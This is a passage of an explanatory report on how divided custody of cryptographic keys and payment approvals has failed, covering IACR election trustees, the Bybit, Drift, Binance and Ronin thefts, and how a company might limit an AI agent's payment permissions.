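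Four cases are too few to show how common these problems are, and public information about the cases was often scarce. Benaloh and colleagues did not test whether trustees would refuse an improper request. But ElectionGuard, the software in the Idaho case, is based on a design by the same three researchers, so their criticism also applies to their own work.

One published method for generating keys jointly has a flaw that lets the last trustee to publish choose the group's secret. Each trustee publishes a disguised version of a secret number, and multiplying the published values gives the group's public key. Suppose trustees disguise their numbers by raising 64 to the power of the secret and keeping the remainder after dividing by 103. The first two trustees publish 61 and 81, whose product leaves a remainder of 100. The third trustee waits to see these values, then decides that the group's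 secret will be 5. The public key must then be the remainder of 64⁵, which is 93, so the third trustee publishes 72, because 100 × 72 also leaves a remainder of 93.

The third trustee now knows the whole secret and can make up the other values the protocol requires so that an honest colleague's checks still pass. The key would appear to require all three trustees, but one could use it alone. Requiring trustees to prove they know their own secret numbers prevents this. The voting system Belenios cites the flawed method but avoids the problem by requiring an extra proof.

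Benaloh and colleagues suggest replacing human trustees with several secure devices from different manufacturers. The devices would decrypt whatever the administrator requested, but would sign a record of every decryption and of the final deletion of their keys. Outsiders could then check the record for unauthorised decryptions. The scheme relies on the devices being secure, and an audit can only reveal misuse after it has happened.

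### The cryptologists' lost key

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) has elected its leaders with the voting system Helios every year since 2010, according to *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026). Its 2025 vote, held to fill four officer and three director positions, ran from 17 October to 16 November, Turner reported on the news site Digit.

Each of the three trustees had generated a separate key, and Helios needed all three to decrypt the result. After voting ended, two trustees uploaded their parts of the decryption, but the third, Moti Yung, had permanently lost his key. IACR (2025) called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". The encrypted votes still existed, but nobody could read them. The election's public page showed which trustee's part was missing.

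On 21 November, the association cancelled the election and started a new one with the same candidates and voter roll. It promised to change the threshold to two-of-three and give the trustees a written procedure. Yung resigned as a trustee and was replaced by Michel Abdalla. The new vote was due to end on 20 December, 34 days after the first. The IACR board page now lists four officers and three directors with terms starting in 2026, so the second election seems to have worked.

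The original rule was meant to stop two trustees from reading the votes together, which two-of-three allows. heise online's *WTF* observes that the cryptologists seem to have considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out.

Benaloh and colleagues had warned the year before that requiring every key is fragile. They described a simple fix in which three trustees sit at a table and each gives a copy of their key to the person on their left. Each trustee then has two of the three keys, so any two trustees together have the full set, but nobody has it alone.

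Yearly proof of possession, like IANA's, would have helped the association only before voting began, when the trustees could still have generated new keys. Once people had voted, a check would only have revealed the problem sooner.

The mistake did less harm than losing a key often does, because members could vote again. If the supplier agent's wallet had the same three-of-three rule, losing one key could make the money in it permanently inaccessible.

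If none of the earlier Helios elections ended in a lockout, the association has had one in 16 years. That is too little data to estimate the risk, which could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 30% per election.

### Comparing these institutions with a busy agent

| Institution | What people divide | How many must act | How often | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank payments | The right to send money | Usually two, and more for large amounts | Many times a day | Mostly failures |
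| Card-data keys | The key itself | Everyone with a component | When installing or replacing a key | Very little |
| Internet root key | Access to the key, and shares of a backup key | Three of seven officers, or five of seven share holders for recovery | About four times a year | Recordings and documents from each ceremony |
| IACR elections | The keys that decrypt the votes | Three of three in 2025, then two of three | Once a year | Each trustee's participation |

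Except for bank payments, people use these arrangements rarely and can prepare each time. The root key operators have a script, spare officers and equipment, a reserved backup date and an audience. The cryptologists also had a public record of who took part, but they had no spare trustee and did not promise a written procedure until after the loss.

Public records are a biased sample of how well divided custody works. Failures such as the jammed safe and the lost key made the news, while a routine ceremony usually gets a blog post at most. The records can also make divided custody look safer than it is, because organisations that publish their procedures may be more careful than most, and two trustees who secretly read votes together would leave no public failure. Readers can't tell even from the root key's detailed record how many attacks the officers deterred, since perhaps nobody tried.

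Custodians cannot hold a ceremony for every action of an agent that acts thousands of times a day. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the median time for the shortest prompt was 16.3 seconds. At that rate, if an agent took 5,000 actions a day, one person would need almost 23 hours to review a day's actions. Two approvers who each reviewed every action would need more than 45 hours between them.

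The people at a root key ceremony also have an easier question to answer than someone approving the supplier agent's payments. They compare a hash to confirm that they have the file Verisign sent. The approver has to decide whether an invoice is genuine and whether the company owes the money, which comparing hashes can't establish.

Companies could delegate routine work the way the root key's officers do. The officers meet a few times a year to authorise Verisign's key, and each signature they produce is valid for at most 21 days. Verisign can then sign the root zone without calling them back. One of Ganesan's mandates would work similarly if several people signed it. For example, three of five managers could meet once a month to authorise a new key for the agent, limited to known suppliers and a total of $50,000. At 5,000 actions a day, one meeting would cover about 150,000 actions.

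The managers would not see individual invoices, just as the officers do not check the contents of the root zone, so a false invoice from a known supplier could still get through if it was within the limit. The managers would also need a faster way to replace a stolen key than IANA's ceremonies, for which the policy allows 30 days' notice.

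## Losses in cases where enough people had approved

A bad payment can also get through when people approve it individually. Between 2020 and 2026, four cryptocurrency companies and a bank each lost about $50 million to about $1.46 billion through transactions that had every approval their rules required. Criminals deceived the approvers in at least three of these cases, and in the bank's case the approvers made a mistake.

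Reports of these losses, like the public records of banks and key ceremonies, mostly cover failures, so they cannot show how many losses the same thresholds prevented. They are more useful for identifying which assumptions failed, although much of the evidence comes from the victims and their suppliers, who often blame each other.

### Bybit

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept a large reserve of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, in a multisig account. Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025) reports that transactions from the account carried signatures from three of six signers. The signers viewed each transaction on a web page run by the company Safe, then signed with hardware wallets, small devices that store a signing key and have their own screen.

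On 21 February 2025, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives approved what they thought was a routine transfer between the company's own wallets. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, Zhou later said the page was on Safe's real website and showed the correct address. But the transaction they signed replaced the program controlling the account with one that attackers had written. The attackers moved about $1.46 billion out of the account within 13 Ethereum blocks, or less than three minutes. Zhou learned of the theft half an hour after signing, when the chief financial officer called to say all the ether was gone, according to a New York Times interview published in Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025).

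The attack had started at Safe. heise online's *Billion-dollar coup* reports that attackers compromised a Safe developer's laptop on 4 February. They used the developer's session tokens for Amazon's cloud service to bypass multi-factor authentication, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025). Session tokens are bearer tokens, so the three signatures protecting $1.46 billion depended partly on bearer credentials used by one person at another company.

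With this access, the attackers changed the code of Safe's web page. The page worked normally for other customers, but when Bybit's signers used it, it displayed the transfer they expected and sent a different transaction to their devices. According to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025), the security firm Sygnia investigated the theft and found the altered code on every computer used to sign, but no break-in to Bybit's own systems. Two minutes after the theft, the attackers restored the original code. They also deleted their malware and the laptop's command history, which left gaps in the investigation.

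Bybit's three signers each had a key, but they all relied on the same web page. The page was a shared cause, in the terms of the earlier probability table, so six signers would have been misled as easily as three.

The hardware wallets could have provided a separate check, but Zhou said he had not read the transaction on his device before signing. An executive at the blockchain analytics company Chainalysis told Communications of the ACM that Bybit's signers had all approved without checking the full details. Reading the screen probably would not have been enough, however. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) compared how common wallet software would display the real and altered transactions. Both appeared mostly as long strings of characters. The most important difference was a setting that changed from 0 to 1, which let outside code run with the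 account's full authority. Bybit had approved a legitimate transaction with the same setting in January, so even a signer who noticed it might not have objected.

This is blind signing, even if the device displayed all the data. Rivas and colleagues do not know exactly what the signers' devices showed, so their images are reconstructions.

Software might have detected the mismatch more easily than a person. Rivas and colleagues infer that the altered page sent Safe's server the original transaction together with a signature for the malicious one. The server could have rejected the mismatched signature, but apparently it did not check whether the two matched. Safe seems to have added this check after the theft. If it had been in place, the first signature might have caused an error before the other executives signed.

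Bybit also had an automated system for detecting suspicious withdrawals. A security researcher told Communications of the ACM that such systems are less effective when an attacker has deceived the people in charge, because the transaction can look like normal activity.

### WazirX and Radiant Capital

Two thefts in 2024 had followed a similar pattern. In July, the Indian exchange WazirX lost more than $230 million from an account that needed four of six signatures. Nairametrics' *WazirX team releases full findings on the $230 million hack* (2024) quotes WazirX's explanation that three employees normally signed with hardware wallets, and Liminal, the separate company that supplied the interface, then added the fourth signature. WazirX says Liminal was responsible for verifying transactions.

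WazirX said its staff signed something different from what Liminal's page showed them. It suspects that the attackers substituted a transaction giving them control of the wallet, according to Entrackr's *Crypto exchange WazirX hit by cyber attack* (2024). Liminal disputes that its platform was at fault, and Inc42's *WazirX Hack* reports that an outside forensic review supported Liminal. Either way, the fourth signature did not stop the theft. The case is weaker evidence than Bybit because the two companies disagree about where the substitution happened.

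Radiant Capital, a cryptocurrency lending service, lost about $50 million in October 2024. Its account required signatures from three of eleven people. The attackers posed as a former contractor and sent a file containing malware, which infected the computers of at least three developers. As at Bybit, the hardware wallets received a different transaction from the one shown on screen. The signers thought they were making a routine adjustment to the rewards that Radiant pays its users, but the transactions they signed gave the attackers control of its lending contracts.

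According to Halborn's *Explained*, the attackers also exploited the fact that transactions sometimes failed for innocent reasons. They could collect a signature on a malicious transaction, make it look as if the attempt had failed, and let the signer try again without causing alarm.

Radiant's signers seem to have been more careful than Bybit's. A developer quoted in OneKey's *One PDF, $50M Gone* said that, as far as he knew, they had used different combinations of operating systems, software and hardware wallets. They also ran each transaction through a simulator to predict its effect. Using different equipment prevents a single flaw from affecting every signer, but it did not stop attackers who infected several machines separately.

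The large group gave the attackers more people to target. If each signer independently has a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least three of eleven are compromised is 1.5%, about 13 times the chance that at least three of five are.

### Drift

Drift is an exchange on the Solana blockchain. A five-member Security Council controlled its settings, and any two members could approve a change that took effect immediately. On 1 April 2026, attackers used approvals from two members to make themselves Drift's administrator. They made Drift accept a nearly worthless token as valuable collateral, removed the limits on withdrawals, and borrowed real assets against it. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) counted 31 withdrawals in about 12 minutes.

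Early reports put the loss at $280 million to $285 million, but Drift later calculated it as $295.4 million in its *Recovery Plan for Affected Users* (2026).

In a statement after the theft, Drift said the attackers had posed as a trading firm and approached its contributors at a conference in autumn 2025. Over the next six months, they met contributors in several countries, discussed trading strategies, deposited more than $1 million of their own money and shared links to software. Drift believes they may have compromised one contributor through a code repository and another through a test version of a wallet app. Opening the repository in a code editor may have been enough to compromise the first contributor, as with the repositories that Shai-Hulud infected.

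It is still unclear what the two council members thought they were approving, or whether they knowingly approved anything. Drift initially blamed "unauthorized or misrepresented transaction approvals" (The Hacker News, 2026). The research firm Four Pillars thinks the attackers disguised the change of administrator as a routine operation. But Nexus Mutual, a company that offers cover against cryptocurrency losses, says in its report *Drift Protocol* that the attackers obtained the approvals through compromised devices. If malware signed without the members' involvement, the attackers stole the power to sign rather than deceiving the members.

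Deception seems more likely. BlockSec found no sign that the attackers had stolen the members' keys. *Why the Drift Protocol Hack Changes Everything About Web3 Security* (Collins, 2026) reports that every member used a hardware wallet but could not verify what they were signing, because such devices show complex Solana transactions as raw data. A hardware wallet normally requires its owner to confirm each signature, so the members probably confirmed transactions they could not read.

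The approvals were also unusual because they did not expire. A Solana transaction normally becomes invalid a minute or two after someone signs it. A durable nonce removes this limit for people who need to sign offline or submit a transaction later, and keeps the transaction valid until someone changes a value stored in a special account. (This nonce prevents a transaction from being used twice, and is unrelated to the secret random nonces in Schnorr signatures.) A member who changes their mind cannot withdraw the signature unless whoever controls that account changes the value.

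BlockSec reconstructed the order of events from public blockchain records:

- **23 March:** Four durable nonce accounts appeared, two of them linked to council members.
- **27 March:** Drift replaced a council member and moved to a new multisig account, which made the earlier approvals useless.
- **30 March:** Another durable nonce account appeared, linked to a member of the new council. BlockSec infers that the attackers again had the two approvals they needed.
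- **1 April:** Drift made a legitimate test withdrawal. About a minute later, the attackers submitted the approved transactions.

The approvals the attackers used were at most about five days old, because any from before 27 March had stopped working. Some accounts nevertheless describe them as weeks or months old. Changing the council invalidated the old approvals, but the attackers replaced them within days. BlockSec suggests that the change may even have helped the attackers, because members expect more administrative requests at such times.

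Even without malware, an approval can remain usable after the reason for it is gone. Suppose two managers approve a $40,000 payment by the supplier agent on Monday, and on Wednesday the real supplier warns them that the invoice is false. If the approval has not expired and nobody can cancel it, whoever holds it can still make the payment.

Drift's investigators concluded with medium to high confidence that the people who robbed Drift had also robbed Radiant. According to Drift (2026), the forensic company Mandiant later attributed the Drift theft to a North Korean group. The FBI also blames North Korea for the Bybit theft. These cases may therefore be better evidence of how one well-funded state attacks than of how a typical criminal does. A company whose agent pays suppliers might face less patient thieves, though its approvers may also be less careful.

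### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

In August 2020, Citibank sent about $894 million of its own money to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. Citibank managed payments on a loan for Revlon and meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. In a 2021 court ruling, Judge Jesse Furman described what went wrong.

Revlon was also rearranging part of the loan. To handle this in Citibank's software, staff had to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then redirect the principal to an internal account so that it would not leave the bank. Redirecting it required filling in three fields, but staff filled in only the one labelled "principal", believing that was enough.

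Citibank required three people to process the payment. A contractor entered it, another checked it, and a Citibank manager gave final approval. All three misunderstood the screen in the same way. The software showed the manager a warning that money would leave the bank, but not the amount. The manager expected the interest to be sent out, so the warning seemed normal.

Nobody had tampered with the display, and the software followed the staff's instructions. The approvals failed because all three people misunderstood the entries in the same way. The second and third reviewers also saw a transaction that someone else had already prepared, like the nurses whose colleagues showed them a syringe and asked whether the dose was right.

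Citibank discovered the mistake the next day. Lenders who had received about $500 million refused to return it, and Furman ruled in their favour, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 2022. Citibank could at least ask a court to order known companies to repay it. Drift, by contrast, reported about a month after the theft that most of the stolen money was still in wallets the attackers controlled.

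### How the proposed remedies would have fared

The judgements about whether a remedy would have worked are based on the reports and cannot be tested. The table leaves out WazirX because the cause of its loss is disputed. The Drift entry depends on the assumption that the council members saw and confirmed the requests.

| Remedy | Bybit | Radiant | Drift | Citibank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing fingerprints on a separate device | Probably | Probably | Only if members knew what the transaction should be | No |
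| A trustworthy description of the effect | Probably | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Approvals that expire within minutes | No | Unclear | Would have made the attack harder | No |
| More approvers using the same tools | No | Might have helped | Might have helped | Unlikely |
| A one-day delay before the action | Yes, if someone was watching | Yes, if someone was watching | Yes, if someone was watching | Probably |

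A second reviewing tool is useful only if it examines the transaction that the signing device received. Radiant's simulator showed nothing suspicious, probably because the infected computers gave it the legitimate transaction and sent the malicious one to the hardware wallet. *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack*, by the security company Trail of Bits, recommends calculating the transaction's hash on a separate, secure computer and comparing it with the hash on the hardware wallet. This comparison would have revealed the substitution at Bybit if the signers had calculated the hash from the transfer they intended to make.

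Collins and colleagues have proposed a standard that would make this comparison easier. A hardware wallet would display a 32-byte fingerprint instead of what Collins describes as 20 pages of raw data. But matching fingerprints show only that two devices have the same transaction. If an attacker persuades a council member that a harmful transaction is routine, and the member calculates the fingerprint from the attacker's version, the fingerprints will match. They would also have matched at Citibank, where the software executed exactly what the staff had entered.

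A readable description could help in all four cases. Bybit's signers would probably have stopped if their devices had displayed "give control of this wallet to a new program". Citibank's manager would probably have stopped on reading "$894 million will leave the bank", since that was about 115 times the expected amount. The source of the description matters as much as its readability, because the pages that deceived Bybit and Radiant were readable. The description has to come from the transaction itself, through a device or program that the attacker does not control. If an agent both prepares a payment and writes the summary for its approvers, they rely on the agent as Bybit's signers relied on Safe's web page.

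Producing such descriptions is difficult. Rivas and colleagues write that Ethereum already has a format for readable messages, but it could not make the instruction nested inside Bybit's transaction readable. Collins describes a second proposed standard under which software makers would supply plain-language descriptions for wallets to display. An attacker's program would presumably have no trusted description, so the wallet would need to block it or show a warning. If legitimate transactions often triggered the same warning, signers would probably learn to ignore it.

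Making approvals expire quickly helps in fewer cases. It would have made no difference at Bybit or Citibank, where the money moved soon after the last approval. At Drift, even a one-week limit would have been too long. The 15-minute limit in Schrock's example would have forced the attackers to get and use both approvals within that time, instead of storing them until a convenient moment. It would not have stopped attackers who could deceive two members at about the same time.

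A three-of-five rule might not have changed the outcome at Drift, although Nexus Mutual argues that it would have, because the attackers would have needed another signer. In the earlier probability table, where each share had a 5% chance of being stolen, moving from two-of-five to three-of-five cut the risk of theft from 2.3% to 0.12%. But if six months of preparation gives each member a 50% chance of approving a malicious request, the same change reduces the attackers' chance of success only from 81% to 50%. These figures depend on members deciding independently, so they overstate the benefit when all the members use the same screen or trust the same visitor.

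A time lock delays an approved action, which gives a company time to cancel it if the approvers have failed. Drift paused its systems at 18:31 UTC, almost two and a half hours after the attackers took control. This was too late to stop the withdrawals, which took 12 minutes, but well within the delay of 24 to 48 hours that Nexus Mutual recommends. According to Nexus Mutual, Drift had removed its delay on 27 March, when it changed the council. A delay only helps if someone watches for suspicious changes. The first durable nonce accounts were publicly visible for nine days and nobody stopped the attack, although a pending change of administrator would have been much easier to recognise.

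Drift said it would combine several of these measures before reopening. Signers would use dedicated devices and check each transaction outside the main signing interface. Important changes would trigger alerts and take effect only after a delay, and signers could no longer use durable nonces. Drift also planned to limit who knows the signers' identities, to make it harder for another false trading firm to find them. These were plans, so they do not show how well the measures work together.

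A company can also limit what its approvers can authorise. Rivas and colleagues point out that Bybit used its account mainly for ordinary transfers, and a simpler account that could not run outside code could have made those transfers. Four Pillars criticises Drift for letting an administrator add a token, choose the source of its price, give it the maximum value as collateral and remove the withdrawal limits in a single transaction. Limits on any of these steps might have reduced the loss even after the attackers took control.

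Such limits have to be part of the account itself. WazirX had a list of approved destination addresses, but its staff managed it through Liminal's interface, and the company suspects that the attackers took control of the whole wallet. If the supplier agent's wallet itself blocked payments to anyone except known suppliers, three deceived managers could not send money to a stranger. That protection would disappear if the same three managers could immediately change the list or replace the wallet's program, so those changes need a separate group of approvers and a delay.

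## Losses in cases where the required people never decided

At Bybit and Citibank, the required number of people approved a bad payment. Thieves can also get a signature that a blockchain accepts as valid when fewer people than required, or none at all, have decided to pay.

### Automated signing at Binance

The largest cryptocurrency theft on record took place at the exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. In its *Security Incident Update*, Binance put the loss at about $6.3 billion and said it had found no evidence that any wallet's private key had leaked. TRM Labs, which traces stolen cryptocurrency, counted slightly more, across ten blockchains, in *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack*. According to Donnelly's *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (2026), Binance's own systems signed every transaction the attacker wrote.

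Customers of an exchange expect to withdraw their money quickly, so exchanges keep some of it in "hot wallets", which sign payments automatically. Binance 14, the Ethereum wallet that lost the most, had sent 18.9 million transactions, far more than any team of approvers could review. An AI agent that makes thousands of payments would need an account that works much the same way.

Binance published its own account of the attack on 3 November. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* that the attack began in June, when an engineer on the wallet team installed a malicious copy of a common developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had learned who worked on the wallets. In September, a fake recruiter persuaded a second engineer to download an "assignment" containing malware onto a work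 computer. On 20 October, the attackers used that computer and an internal AI tool to reach the computers of the first engineer and a third engineer.

The attackers found a token on the first engineer's machine for deploying software to Binance's servers. The token evidently worked for anyone who presented it, because the attackers used it from the third engineer's computer. They used it to start their own program inside Binance's systems, and that program sent payment requests to the company's signing service. The service apparently accepted any request from inside the company as a genuine withdrawal.

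The signing key may even have been divided into shares. Basis Desk's *Binance Details $6.34B Hot Wallet Exploit Path* (2026), an AI-generated summary of another outlet's reporting, describes the hot wallets as using multi-party computation, the technique behind threshold signatures. If so, dividing the key protected it from theft, but the money was still lost because the machines holding the shares signed what the service gave them.

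Binance already had considerable protection on its employees' computers, though better protection would have helped. The company said it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026. If a company faces 58 such attacks in a year and has a 98% chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁸, or about 69%. A payment system therefore has to stay secure even when an attacker controls one engineer's computer.

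A limit on total payments might have prevented most of the loss. *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the first transfers, which alerted Binance, came to almost $400 million. Another $1.4 billion in bitcoin left while staff investigated, and the largest single transfer came 19 minutes after the first. If the signing service had stopped automatically at $400 million, about $5.9 billion would not have been stolen. The limit would have needed separate protection, since an attacker who can deploy software might otherwise deploy a version of the service without the limit.

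Outsiders could not tell how the attackers had got the signatures, because a stolen key and a misused signing service produce identical ones. Only Binance's internal records can distinguish the two. The security company Blockaid detected the largest transfer within two minutes, and about ten minutes later its software attributed the transfer to a stolen private key, according to a Chinese translation of its analysis in FintecDaily's *深度复盘币安 55 亿美元被盗案* (2026). Binance's account contradicts that explanation.

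### The delegation that handed over a whole wallet

An ordinary Ethereum account could once carry out only transactions signed with its key, one at a time. In May 2025, Ethereum added EIP-7702, which lets the key's holder sign a delegation, a short message that makes the network run a particular program whenever someone calls the account. Delegations have legitimate uses, such as combining ten payments into one transaction.

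The danger is that the program, rather than the key, then determines who else can spend the money. A researcher who reconstructed the program used against Binance found that it accepted commands only from the attacker and sent everything wherever the attacker chose. Binance's signing service signed 50 delegations to it, and one took effect at 20:20 UTC. Just over three minutes later, the attacker moved about $2.53 billion from Binance 14 in a single transaction.

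The wallet held 64 assets, so emptying it with ordinary payments would have taken about 64 signatures, and Binance could have noticed any of them. After the delegation, the attacker needed no more signatures from Binance. A limit on the size of each payment would not have caught the delegation, because the message moves no money. The signing service would have needed a rule limiting the kinds of message it could sign, and it could probably refuse every delegation for a wallet that only pays withdrawals.

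Changing keys does not cancel a delegation. Ethereum calculates an ordinary account's address from its original key, so the owner cannot replace that key and keep the account. A new key creates a new account, and the old account still follows the attacker's program. Refreshing the shares of a threshold key does not cancel the delegation either, since the public key stays the same. Replacing laptops and revoking deployment tokens stops new requests to the signing service but leaves the delegation on the blockchain.

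To end a delegation, the owner has to use the original key to sign another that cancels or replaces it. A company that destroys the original key as a precaution therefore loses its only means of cancelling. If several machines hold the key in shares, they must be able to sign a cancellation together, and software built only for withdrawals may not support this.

Binance said it lost time because it had to develop procedures for withdrawing authorisations during the attack. According to Basis Desk, Binance cancelled the delegations at 00:10 UTC, almost four hours after the first one took effect.

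In the meantime, the delegation exposed money outside the wallet. Binance 14 also controlled a second account, which held USDC, a stablecoin. That account's only rule was that Binance 14 could move the money, so the attacker used Binance 14 to take about $823 million in two transfers. According to Donnelly, Binance's operations also kept sending money to the compromised wallet.

Stablecoin issuers can freeze the coins, which helped Binance and its partners freeze about $2.85 billion. They cannot freeze ether or bitcoin this way. Binance promised to cover the losses itself. The FBI and TRM Labs attribute the theft to TraderTraitor, the North Korean group that the FBI also blames for the Bybit theft, but North Korea denies it.

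Donnelly writes that another exchange, Bitget, lost $387 million "the same way" in September 2026, also to North Korea. Donnelly published this the day after the Binance theft, before Binance had explained it in detail, so the brief comparison is weak evidence that the two thefts had the same cause.

### Permissions that avoid the threshold

A multisig account can have a similar weakness without any signing service. Its owners may want to let one person, or an agent, do routine work without collecting signatures every time. Safe, whose software Bybit used, lets them add a program called a module, which can move money without the usual signatures. The owners approve the module once, with the normal number of signatures, and its own rules govern its transfers from then on.

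On 16 November 2026, a Safe wallet reportedly lost $6.45 million through one member's key that had broad rights of this kind. The thief did not have to meet the wallet's threshold.

In the earlier probability table, a three-of-five rule gave a 0.12% chance of theft. If one of the five members can also empty the wallet alone, the chance is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00048 = 5.05%

The chance that a thief gets at least three of the other four keys is 0.00048. Giving one member the permission makes theft about 44 times as likely. If all five members have it, the chance of theft rises to 22.6%, and the company would be safer with one keyholder.

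An agent needs some permissions to act between approvals, so limiting them is more practical than removing them all. If the supplier agent's key can pay only known suppliers, up to $50,000 a month, a thief still has a 5% chance of stealing it but can do much less with it. The module also has to apply those limits to everything the key can do. A key that cannot send money to strangers might still be able to sell the wallet's assets at a terrible price to a buyer working for the thief, or let another program spend them.

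### Chainflip's jointly held key

Chainflip, a service for exchanging coins between blockchains, lost about $12 million on 21 November 2026. It keeps customers' money in vaults controlled by one signing key, which validators hold jointly. Validators are computers, run by different operators, that check transactions and sign the valid ones. White, who keeps a public catalogue of cryptocurrency losses, explains that there are 150 validators, that each should have only a share of the key, and that 100 must take part in every signature. The validators replace the key every three days.

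The transfer that took the money nevertheless had a valid signature from the vault's key. According to *Chainflip Hack* (Stone, 2026), Chainflip traced the preparations to 11 November, when the attacker funded a wallet through a service that hides where money came from. The attacker then bought FLIP, the token that validators put up as a deposit, and registered a validator on 20 November, the day before the theft.

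The attacker is extremely unlikely to have stolen 100 shares one by one. If each validator had an independent 5% chance of losing its share, the chance of an attacker getting at least 100 of the 150 would be less than one in 10⁹⁰. The loss therefore suggests that the validators' risks were not independent or that the attacker did not need 100 shares.

Chainflip said it had "identified the mechanism of key exposure" but had not published it by 23 November. Its wording suggests that the key itself became known, unlike at Binance. It also said it had identifying information about "the validator and servers used", so a single validator may have been enough. This would be possible if the key-generation or signing software had a flaw that let one dishonest participant learn the key.

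Such flaws have existed elsewhere. In 2023, the custody company Fireblocks disclosed that one dishonest participant could extract the whole key from several widely used implementations of threshold ECDSA. The election protocol described earlier had a comparable weakness, because the last trustee to publish could choose the group's secret. Neither case shows what happened at Chainflip. The attacker may have registered the validator for another reason, or may have broken into many operators' machines through a program they all used.

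Replacing the key every three days does little against a flaw that exposes the whole key at once, since the thief can use it immediately. Raising the threshold would not help either if all 150 validators run the same faulty program.

When a network accepts anyone with a large enough deposit, one wealthy operator could run many validators under different names. A company that chooses five managers avoids this problem because it knows that they are five people. Chainflip's 150 validators may have fewer than 150 independent operators, although nothing published suggests that the attacker ran many of them.

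Chainflip had lost 736,442 USDT, a dollar stablecoin, in a smaller theft in September. After the November theft, it suspended deposits, withdrawals and exchanges and offered to let the attacker keep 10% if they returned the rest. The offer's deadline passed without any announcement that the money had been returned.

### Holders who were not independent

A threshold can also fail even when the mathematics is sound and every share is genuine. Ronin, a blockchain built for the game Axie Infinity, had nine validators in 2022, and five had to sign any withdrawal of money from the bridge that connected it to Ethereum. Sky Mavis, the company that made the game, ran four of the nine.

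The fifth signature came from a validator run by Axie DAO, the game's community organisation. In November 2021, Axie DAO had allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf while the network was overloaded. Sky Mavis said the arrangement ended the following month, but nobody withdrew the permission. Attackers who had broken into Sky Mavis could therefore get all five signatures. In March 2022, they took more than $600 million. The company discovered the theft six days later, after a user could not withdraw money.

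The next table applies the same 5% risk to this arrangement. It treats Sky Mavis as one target, so a thief who breaks into the company gets all four of its keys.

| Who controls Ronin's nine keys | Chance that a thief gets five |
|---|---|
| Nine independent operators | 0.003% |
| One company with four keys, and five independent operators | 1.1% |
| The same, but the company can also sign for a fifth operator | 5% |

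In the middle row, the thief still has to compromise the company and any one of the other five operators. Because of the forgotten permission, compromising the company alone was enough, so Ronin was no safer than a wallet with one keyholder.

Sky Mavis responded by raising the threshold to eight. That makes theft much harder, because anyone who breaks into the company must also compromise four more operators. But withdrawals now stop if two or more validators are unavailable, which would happen 7.1% of the time if each were independently unavailable 5% of the time. An outage at Sky Mavis alone would also stop withdrawals, as long as the company ran four validators.

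Multichain, another bridge, used threshold signing and said its key was divided among separate computers. In July 2023, about $126 million left its wallets without explanation. A week later, the remaining team said that Chinese police had detained the chief executive, known as Zhaojun, in May, and that all the servers holding shares of the key ran under his personal cloud account. Anyone who controlled that account could control every share.

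It is not publicly known who moved the money, or whether it was a thief, an insider or someone with access to Zhaojun's equipment. The team's account shows that concentrated custody can cause a lockout and a theft together. The staff could not reach the servers to run the service properly, but someone else could still use them to take the money. Multichain shut down soon afterwards.

At Ronin and Chainflip, the threshold was supposed to count operators whose computers had each independently checked that a withdrawal was genuine. Nobody expected a person to read each one. A company that gives shares of a credential to automated services relies on the same kind of checking. If three servers all take their information from one database, their approvals effectively amount to a single check.

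### Counting independent holders on every path

To find out how many people really control its money, a company can start by listing every way the money can leave. These include ordinary payments, an agent's spending permission, a change to the wallet's program or list of owners, a recovery procedure, and a delegation or approval that someone signed earlier and never cancelled. If one account can spend from another, as Binance 14 could, every way out of the first account is also a way out of the second.

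For each path, the company writes down which keys and approvals it needs. It then replaces each one with whoever could use it or produce it, including administrators, suppliers and anyone who can install software on the machine. If the same person appears several times, that person counts once. The smallest group that could complete the path is its real threshold:

real threshold of the account = lowest real threshold of any path

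Suppose the supplier agent's company describes its wallet as three-of-five because three of its five managers must sign each payment. The full list might look like this:

| Path | Rule on paper | Smallest group that could use it | Most they could take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers sign a payment | Three of five | One administrator, if the managers' keys are on laptops that this person controls | Everything |
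| The agent pays a known supplier | The agent alone | Anyone who can install software on its server | $50,000 a month |
| Someone restores the wallet from backup copies | None | One person who can open the safe | Everything |
| A program from last year's trial still has a delegation | None | Whoever controls that program | Everything |

The wallet's real threshold is one person, and three of the four paths give access to all the money. If each of those three paths has an independent 5% chance a year that one person misuses it or loses control of it, the company has a 14.3% chance a year of losing all the money. Requiring four managers instead of three would not reduce that chance. Cancelling the old delegation and dividing the backup between two independent people would reduce it to about 5.2%, and moving the managers' keys onto separate hardware wallets would reduce it further.

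The agent's path also needs only one person, but it is less urgent because its limit is low. This holds only if the person who can install software on the agent's server cannot raise the limit. The company should therefore treat changing the limit as another path, with its own row in the table.

Whether people count as independent also depends on the danger. Five managers in different cities may count as five people against a burglar, but as one against a flaw in the wallet program they all use, and perhaps as one against an order from their chief executive. The company can count separately for theft, pressure and faulty software, and pay most attention to the lowest number.

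The count goes out of date whenever someone grants a permission, moves a server or leaves the company. Ronin's count would have changed in November 2021, when Axie DAO let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf, and again the next month if anyone had withdrawn that permission. Where the system supports expiry dates, setting one on each permission means relying less on someone remembering to withdraw it.

A company can check part of its list by trying to send a small sum along each path with fewer people than the rule requires. Those trying should include the person who deploys the company's software, because a token belonging to someone in that role made it possible to reach Binance's wallets. If a payment goes through, that path needs repair, but failed attempts do not prove that the list is complete.

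## How agents' wallets, payment rights and accounts are held today

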